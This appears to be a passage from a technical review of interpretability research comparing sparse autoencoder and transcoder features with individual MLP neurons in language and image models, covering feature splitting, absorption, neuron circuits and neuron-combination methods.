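Stability also helps distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues randomised GPT-2's weights, most of the stable features disappeared, while the description scores could remain high. Reproducibility is still only a minimum requirement, because principal components come out the same every time and need not be units the network uses.

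### Features that split as the dictionary grows

The features an autoencoder learns also depend on how many it is allowed to have. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary size gives a complete list of features that have no smaller parts. They compared eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, for the same layer of GPT-2.

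One test of completeness, called stitching, moves features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the dictionary now represents the same thing twice, and the new feature should replace an old one instead. Features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction. When the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 of the larger dictionary's features fell below this threshold, including one for the phrase "make sure". The reconstruction error kept falling up to the largest dictionary, so none of the sizes was a natural stopping point.

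Many of the other features were narrower versions of old ones, an effect called feature splitting. For example, a feature for punctuation might be replaced by separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. But Leask and colleagues also found features that seemed to merge several old ones. Suppose a picture can show one of three shapes in one of three colours. Six features can describe every picture, but each picture needs two of them, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so each picture needs only one. Requiring an autoencoder to use few features at a time favours the nine, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

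To look for such merged features, they trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. It described each of the 49,152 features as a combination of about four more basic ones, drawn from a set of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein combined features for scientists, Germany, famous people and a few other things, including words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

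These decompositions captured only 55% of the variation among the directions, so they missed much of what distinguishes one feature from another. A network that has to tell Einstein from other famous German scientists needs something specific to him. Leask and colleagues show that many features have recognisable parts, though not that the network itself works with those parts. This refutes the idea that a larger dictionary brings us to indivisible units.

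#### Keeping the broad features

Splitting by itself may be harmless, since we can speak of punctuation or of commas, depending on what we want to explain. It becomes a problem when the broad feature remains but is no longer active for some of the cases it should cover, which researchers call absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of different sizes on a small model that writes children's stories. A dictionary with 300 features had one for female words and names. In a dictionary with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature was no longer active for "Lily", which had its own feature. Anyone who relied on the broad feature would conclude that the model does not treat Lily as female.

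Their remedy is to train several dictionaries of increasing size inside one another, like Russian dolls. Each smaller dictionary consists of the first m features of the largest and has to reconstruct the activations by itself. The total error is

L = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²,

added up over the chosen sizes m, where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features.

Suppose the activations for "Lily" are F + L, where F is the direction for female names, L is specific to Lily, and the two are perpendicular with length one. An ordinary autoencoder can learn one feature for F and another for F + L. The second alone reconstructs the activations for "Lily", so the F feature stays inactive. In the nested version, the smallest dictionary might contain the F feature but nothing specific to Lily. The squared error of that dictionary's reconstruction is then 2 if the F feature is inactive and 1 if it is active,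 so nested training favors keeping it active on "Lily".

In artificial data with a known hierarchy, Bussmann and colleagues' nested dictionaries recovered the broad features without gaps, while an ordinary autoencoder did not. In Gemma-2-2B, the nested dictionaries had less absorption and were better at finding concepts and removing selected ones, though they reconstructed activations slightly less accurately. Because the removal test changes the model's activations, the improvement goes beyond neater descriptions.

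This largely answers the complaint about gaps. It doesn't produce a final list of units, because the researcher still chooses the nested sizes, and therefore how broad the broadest features will be. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nested training keeps the early features general but does not ensure that the same useful features recur across training runs.

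## The case for neurons in language models

Autoencoder features depend on the autoencoder's starting weights and dictionary size. Neurons avoid both problems because they can be found without training a second model. In 2025 and 2026, several groups went back to the neurons of language models and compared them directly with learned features. The neurons did better than most researchers had expected, though not on every test.

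### A neuron in a gated layer

A transformer alternates two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between words, and layers called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) process each word separately. The neurons in this section are inside the MLPs. In most current language models, these layers are gated, which means that each neuron has two lists of input weights instead of one. If x is the residual stream at one word, the neuron computes

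g = w_gate · x

u = w_up · x

a = SiLU(g) · u

and adds a · w_out to the stream. The function SiLU(g) = g/(1 + e⁻ᵍ) is close to g when g is large and close to zero when g is very negative, so g acts as a gate:

| g | u | Activation a |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 11.8 |
| 4 | −3 | −11.8 |
| −4 | 3 | −0.2 |

Unlike a ReLU neuron, this one can have strong activations of either sign, and the two signs add opposite things to the stream. When the gate is wide open, a is roughly

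gu = ¼(u + g)² − ¼(u − g)².

Strong positive activations therefore depend on the sum of the two lists of weights, and strong negative ones on their difference. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports that the sum and the difference are nearly perpendicular, and treats each neuron as two units, one for each sign. Llama-3.1-8B, the model used in several of these studies, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers.

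### Why researchers turned to learned features

Many of these neurons seem to respond to several kinds of text. In a small Gemma 3 model, Bağcı and colleagues found one neuron that responds to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and another that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. According to Shone and Dunlap, the field also moved away from neurons because representations seemed to change from layer to layer, and because some computations, such as recalling a fact, seemed to involve a great many neurons. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) adds that lists of neurons had no stated threshold for inclusion, and that one study's readings did not carry over to the next.

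Sparse autoencoders were one response. Another was the transcoder, which imitates what an MLP does instead of rebuilding its activations. It takes the layer's input x and predicts the layer's output y:

y ≈ W_dec · sparse(W_enc x + b) + c,

where "sparse" keeps a few features and sets the rest to zero. Each feature has an encoder direction that activates it and a decoder direction that it adds to the output, much like a neuron. The dictionary is usually far larger than the set of neurons, however, and only a few features are active at a time. Researchers can put transcoders in place of the MLPs and trace how one feature affects another.

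The drawback is that this adds a second model, which may differ from the first. *Calibrated concept profiles* points out that researchers who study neurons can remove the same units they described and see what those units do. They can also repeat the reading at a later stage of training.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues argued that earlier comparisons had underrated neurons partly because they measured them at the MLP's output, which is the sum of a · w_out over all its neurons. This sum mixes the neurons together, and no nonlinearity favours one axis of the output over another. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations a, before the output weights mix them.

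Their main test was whether Llama-3.1-8B chooses a verb that agrees with its subject:

| Type of sentence | Beginning | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

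For each type, they selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences that differed in number, and tested the selection on 40 others. Let m be the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. They kept the neurons that contributed most to m, fixed all the others at their average activations, and calculated

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) ÷ (m_full − m_none),

where m_none is the score with every neuron at its average. If m is 5 for the full model, 1 with every neuron at its average and 4.8 for the circuit, faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95. They also did the reverse, fixing only the circuit's neurons. The same formula then gives what they call completeness, which should be near zero, because a high value would mean that the remaining neurons can do the job as well.

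#### Estimating each neuron's contribution

Arora and colleagues first ranked the neurons with integrated gradients, which averages a gradient along a path. Circuits made of activations were then about 100 times smaller than circuits of similar quality made of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than those made of autoencoder features.

A different ranking method, RelP, closed the gap. It freezes parts of the calculation at their values for the current input. For example, it treats SiLU(g) as g times a constant and holds the attention weights constant. This makes the model much simpler to differentiate, and RelP needs only one backward pass where integrated gradients took ten. A neuron's score is its gradient in this simplified model multiplied by the difference between its activations for the two sentences in a pair.

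RelP halves the gradients wherever two quantities are multiplied, as in the gate, because multiplying each input by its gradient would otherwise count the result twice. For example, if g = 3, u = 2 and the frozen constant is 1, then a = 6, but the contributions are 3·2 for g and 2·3 for u, which add up to 12.

About 200 neurons chosen with this ranking gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. They did about as well as features from a public set of autoencoders with eight times as many features as dimensions. Arora and colleagues used the simplification only to choose the neurons and ran the final tests on the original model. Neurons also performed nearly as well as autoencoder features in two Gemma 2 models.

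The count of 200 is impressively small for a model with nearly 460,000 neurons, especially since a neuron active at two words is counted twice. But the circuit accounts only for the choice between a singular and a plural verb. The other neurons stay at their average activations and still supply whatever the sentences have in common.

#### From Dallas to Austin

A second test required two steps of reasoning. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues used attribution to find 257 neurons, then picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched the groups Anthropic researchers had found earlier with transcoders in a different model.

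Arora and colleagues then multiplied the activations of each group by a chosen factor. Weakening the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Every group except "state" could change the top answer. Scaling a single neuron in the "say a capital" group, neuron 8079 in layer 23, switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

This is strong evidence that some single neurons have a recognisable role, but it is little evidence about the other 234 neurons in the Dallas circuit, which the researchers left out of their diagram. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

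#### Whether the neurons in a circuit have meanings

The neurons in a small circuit may not each represent a clear concept. In the three-neuron code for cats, cars and trees, the first two neurons together identify a cat, although each responds to two things. A sparse computation involves few neurons, but researchers still have to establish what each one represents.

Arora and colleagues examined the neurons in their circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". Many of the neurons' automatic descriptions had no obvious connection to grammar, including one that mentioned the names of scholars. When the researchers read the passages that activated that neuron most, they found that it responded to the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino", which take a plural verb. Its activations of the opposite sign were responses to plural verbs and nouns in other languages. The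 neuron therefore had a role that made sense for the task, which its description left out.

Another neuron activated negatively on plural subjects in English and positively, though less cleanly, on plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. The researchers analysed only five neurons this way, chosen as the most important features. The circuit had 500 nodes, and for most of them we have only the automatic descriptions.

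### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons and learned features give similar circuits, it may be because many of the features are neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this on 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They call a feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder both closely match those of the same neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. In most of the transcoders, these features formed a separate cluster.

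Neuron features were a minority of each dictionary, but on average they were active more than ten times as often as other features. In many of the models, they accounted for over half of all feature activations in late layers. In the Gemma 3 family, this share rose from 58% in the smallest model to 83% in the largest. The share was much lower in early layers.

A typical copy is active only about a third as often as its neuron, mostly when the neuron is strongly active. A transcoder may therefore make a neuron clearer simply by leaving out its weaker activity.

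#### What returns in a second training run

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random start. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder both had a close match in the second run:

| Features in the dictionary | Shared with the second run | Shared features that match a neuron | Share of all activations from neuron features |
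|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) | 25.0% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 (74%) | 20.2% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 (67%) | 16.3% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 (62%) | 19.6% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) | 12.8% |

In the smallest dictionary, 94% of the neuron features reappeared, compared with about 9% of the others. This suggests an explanation for some of the autoencoder instability described in the previous section. The features that reappear are often those that already have a matching neuron in the network.

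However, the shares in the last column are well below one half. These transcoders keep a fixed number of features active, and most of the public ones that gave the higher shares were trained differently. When the encoder started from the neurons' directions, 92% of features had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a neuron, compared with 11% after a random start. The share of neuron features therefore depends partly on the training method. Shabalin and Piotrowski add that in another type of transcoder, a substantial number of features recurred without matching any neuron.

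#### Which features match the layer's computation

A feature can recur without playing the same part in the original layer, so Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the outputs of the MLP and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the full transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored about the same, while all the other features together scored only about 0.05.

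This is good evidence that the neuron features account for most of the agreement, but 0.3 is a low score. The test also covers only small changes, and a transcoder could be better or worse at predicting the effect of a large one, such as setting a feature to zero.

Feucht and colleagues located addition in 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Shabalin and Piotrowski later found transcoder features that matched these neurons. Removing the features' contributions reduced the accuracy of addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

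They also compared how well neurons and transcoders could replace an MLP. Keeping only the most active neurons worked badly until the researchers trained a linear map to correct the output. With this correction, the predictions were closer to the original model's than with transcoders, although transcoders still reconstructed the layer's output more accurately. Part of what a transcoder reconstructs may therefore have little effect on the model's predictions.

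#### Strong activity, weak activity and rare phrases

An automated test measured how easily one can distinguish a unit's examples. Neurons and transcoder features scored about equally when the examples were the passages that activate a unit most. When the passages came from the whole range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the features' scores. People had the same difficulty distinguishing examples for neurons in image networks.

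Transcoders had their clearest advantage over neurons with specific two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 of these phrases and chose the neuron and the transcoder feature that best indicated each one. The chosen neurons ranked passages with the phrase above passages without it 98.8% of the time. But the passage that most activated each unit contained the phrase for 75.6% of the features and almost none of the neurons.

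These results are compatible because a neuron that responds to food in general would activate more on "hot dog" than on most random text, but the passage that activates it most could be about soup. The neurons are useful for detecting the phrases without being dedicated to them. Larger sets of neurons may do better. In a Gemma 4 model with many more neurons, the top passage contained the phrase in 20.1% of cases.

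### Six neurons for the word after "an"

Arora and colleagues started from tasks that people had chosen. Shilov and colleagues looked for groups of neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses repeatedly, whatever the task. They call these groups communities and find them in four steps:

1. For each of 10 million pieces of text, estimate how much every neuron influences the model's top prediction for the next word, by multiplying its activation by the gradient. Keep the five most influential neurons in each layer.
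2. Connect two neurons if they appear together much more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
3. Divide the resulting network into closely connected groups.
4. Test each group on new text by removing it, and then by keeping it while removing the other neurons in the same layers.

To measure the effect of a removal, they compared the original probabilities p of all possible next words with the new probabilities q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

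D = Σ p · ln(p/q).

The divergence is zero if nothing changes. If the model was originally certain of one word, a divergence of 0.05 means that this word still has a probability of 95%, and a divergence of 5 means that it has less than 1%.

One community has six neurons, in six layers, that favour words starting with a vowel sound after "an". The researchers tested it on 8,000 texts ending in "an". Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, whereas removing six random neurons changed most predictions very little. They then kept the six neurons and four "always on" neurons, which rank among the most influential in their layers for more than a fifth of texts. Removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those six layers gave a median divergence of only 0.053.

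So within those layers, the six neurons are close to sufficient. The other 26 layers remained intact, and they may well be mainly responsible for choosing between "essential" and "important". The community supplies the rule about vowels, which is only part of the prediction.

#### Redundancy within the group

Shilov and colleagues also tested every subset of the six neurons on 100 texts for which the group had passed the tests, keeping the four "always on" neurons each time:

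| Neurons kept from the six | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| The ones in layers 14 and 5 | 0.07 |
| All except the ones in layers 14 and 5 | 0.65 |
| All except the ones in layers 14, 5 and 12 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 has the largest effect of the six on its own, but the other five can replace it almost completely. Anyone who removed one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that none of the six matters, as in the example of two neurons that both detect a bed. Other groups are less redundant. In one that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

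#### How much of the model's behaviour the groups cover

In the figure of 10.3% of new texts covered mentioned earlier (3% for a random baseline), a text counted as covered if a group of up to 128 neurons passed the tests for at least one layer. The share fell to 8.7% when one group had to account for at least four layers, and to 3.3% when it had to account for twelve. Coverage therefore means that a group accounts for what particular layers contribute, not for the whole prediction.

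Most of the communities that a language model sorted into types had narrow jobs. Of all those sorted, 42% completed common phrases, and another 20% made a particular word less likely. Only 3% handled grammar, but they made up 15% of the covered texts because rules such as the one for "an" apply so often. Retrieval and computation, including arithmetic, made up about 3% of the covered texts. The results are therefore most convincing for frequent, local decisions about the next word.

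The method may miss other cases. It analyzes only the last position in the text, so it cannot follow a calculation in which some neurons process a number at an earlier position. Each run also assigns a neuron to only one group, although a neuron could take part in several.

### How many neurons a whole prediction needs

Tigges and colleagues asked whether neurons are sparse in general, not just for selected behaviours. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP consists of many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each word to a few of them. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

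They then traced what activates each neuron and how later parts of the model use its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. This method tests whether a neuron does the same job in each text that activates it, rather than whether the texts look alike. It fits Cammarata's view that many apparent mixtures are extensions of one pattern.

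AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Using the descriptions to simulate strong activations reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments.

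The 95% figure is the weakest of these results because random text rarely exposes a description that is too broad. A neuron that responds to a mixture of things can also score well. In the Gemma 3 model that Bağcı and colleagues examined, the neuron for mathematical notation and everyday prose had an automatic description score of 0.93. The simulation is better evidence because the predicted activations have to work inside the model, but it covers only strong activity.

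#### A smaller share of a larger number

The 92.2% excludes the "shared expert", which processes every word and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. inneratom-ai (2026), a pseudonymous author or group, calculates in the post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that Tigges and colleagues' rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, rather than 7.8%, when the shared expert is included. Ranking all the neurons together reduces this to 12% for the same 2.9% rise in error.

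The post also applied that limit to 23 models. In each family without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word but a larger number:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per word |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

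These numbers are hundreds of times larger than the 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement. The results are consistent because subject–verb agreement is a single grammatical choice, while the larger numbers cover everything the model predicts. But a researcher trying to explain an arbitrary prediction completely would have to account for a number of neurons closer to the larger figures, even if every neuron had a perfect description.

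The router may also make neurons look clearer than they are. Each expert receives only some of the words, so its neurons receive fewer kinds of input. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that sorting the words with an ordinary clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did. At the time of the post, inneratom-ai had not repeated this test on the Qwen model, whose router depends less on which word it receives.

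#### Spread out but still readable

A computation can involve many neurons and still be understandable. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. These findings answer two of the objections that had turned researchers away from neurons, at least for the cases Shone and Dunlap tested.

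A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), used neurons for practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour. The advantage of neurons in these tasks is that they need no training, but a researcher with good labels may still prefer a classifier.

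### Features built from neurons

A middle position between single neurons and free directions treats a feature as a combination of a few neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a small example in Gemma 3 4B. When the model translates the Russian word for "red", three mixed neurons in layer 22 are active, and none is dedicated to red. Some transcoder features combined two to four neurons into a cleaner representation of "red".

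Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, look for such combinations directly. They collect MLP activations in a table A, with one row for each neuron and one column for each word in the text, and approximate it as

A ≈ FS.

Each column of F is a feature, a list of weights on the neurons. S gives the strength of every feature at every word. The strengths cannot be negative, as in the factorisation of images, but the weights can, so the method suits neurons whose activations can be positive or negative. After each update, the method sets all but the largest weights in each feature to zero.

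Multiplying one of these features by the neurons' output weights directly shows what it adds to the residual stream. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, Shafran and colleagues found that the features were about as good as public autoencoders at detecting the concepts in their descriptions, and better at steering the model's writing towards them. They often steered at least as well as directions calculated from examples of a known concept.

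#### Days of the week

The features for the seven days had many neurons in common, while each day also had some of its own. Shafran and colleagues strengthened these sets separately in GPT-2 Large after the words "I think that" and measured the change in the model's scores for the names of days:

| Neurons strengthened | Monday | Thursday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all seven days | +5.8 | +5.8 | +4.7 |
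| Specific to Monday | +2.0 | −1.2 | −0.1 |
| Specific to Thursday | −0.9 | +4.5 | −0.5 |
| Specific to Sunday | −0.4 | −2.0 | +2.6 |

The shared neurons raise all the days, while the specific ones mainly raise their own day and lower most others. "Monday" is therefore a group of neurons, some of which represent a day in general while others distinguish Monday from the other days. This structure would also produce feature splitting, since a small dictionary could have one feature for all the days and a larger dictionary could have one for each day.

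Shafran and colleagues tested fewer than 500 features at a time. A typical autoencoder has far more, so it isn't clear that the method would work for everything a layer represents. The solution can also depend on the starting values. The weekday example is unusually tidy, because people already think of the days as variations on one idea.

#### Taking one neuron's weights apart

ROTATE, the method in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva), instead divides one neuron into several parts. It works on the neuron's weights, so it needs no text. Multiplying the weights w by the table that the model uses to choose words gives one score for every word in the vocabulary. If a neuron has a single clear job, we would expect a few words' scores to stand out sharply.

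Avrahamy and colleagues measure this with kurtosis, the average of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴ over the word scores z, where μ is their mean and σ their standard deviation. A bell-shaped distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If one word in a thousand scores 1 and all the others score 0, the kurtosis is about 1,000. In two models, neurons that earlier researchers had found to represent single concepts had unusually high kurtosis.

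The method adjusts a direction v to reduce

L = −λ · ln(1 + kurtosis) + 1 − cos(w, v),

where λ sets the balance between the two aims. The first part favours directions with a few outstanding words, and the second keeps v close to the original neuron. After finding one direction, the method hides its most prominent words and searches again, up to 50 times.

Avrahamy and colleagues used the earlier generated texts to test the description of each part. Depending on the model and layer, 46 to 71% of ROTATE's parts passed, compared with 34 to 49% for the better of two methods based on autoencoder features. But ROTATE had an advantage, because those autoencoders were trained to describe the residual stream rather than to divide a neuron. More than half of ROTATE's parts still failed in both Gemma layers tested.

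Both methods keep a connection to the model's own neurons, and their results are consistent. A neuron for days in general contributes to seven features, and a neuron with several kinds of output words can contribute to several unrelated ones. Neither method shows that every feature is a combination of a few neurons, because Shafran and colleagues impose this by removing the smaller weights, and ROTATE penalises directions that move far from the starting neuron.

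### Whether the results carry over to image networks

A small group of neurons in one layer of an image network can also account for most of a decision. In Bau and colleagues' test with ski resorts, accuracy was 81.4% with the full layer, 77.7% with only the 20 most important neurons and 53.5% with those 20 removed. With guessing at 50% as the baseline, faithfulness is 27.7/31.4, or 0.88, and completeness is 0.11.

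It is less certain that the individual neurons will be as clear. The image classifiers in that work have ReLU neurons without gates, so they have no strong negative activity to treat as a separate unit. A language model's neurons also add their outputs to a stream that the model later converts into words, and both ROTATE and part of the evidence from Shone and Dunlap depend on reading those words. A neuron in the middle of an image classifier has no comparable vocabulary. The clearest examples from language models, such as the rule for "an", involve exact and very frequent patterns, whereas the same object rarely looks identical in two photographs.

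Direct comparisons in image networks have so far favoured combinations or parts of neurons over whole neurons. Colin and colleagues found that people recognised factors more reliably than neurons in both ResNet50 and VGG16. Bağcı and colleagues found subunits of neurons in DINOv2 whose activations a single label predicted much better than those of whole neurons. Neither group tested whether a few neurons, ranked with a method like RelP, would account for the network's outputs as well as learned features do. One could run that test on the same classifiers and have people judge the selected neurons separately.
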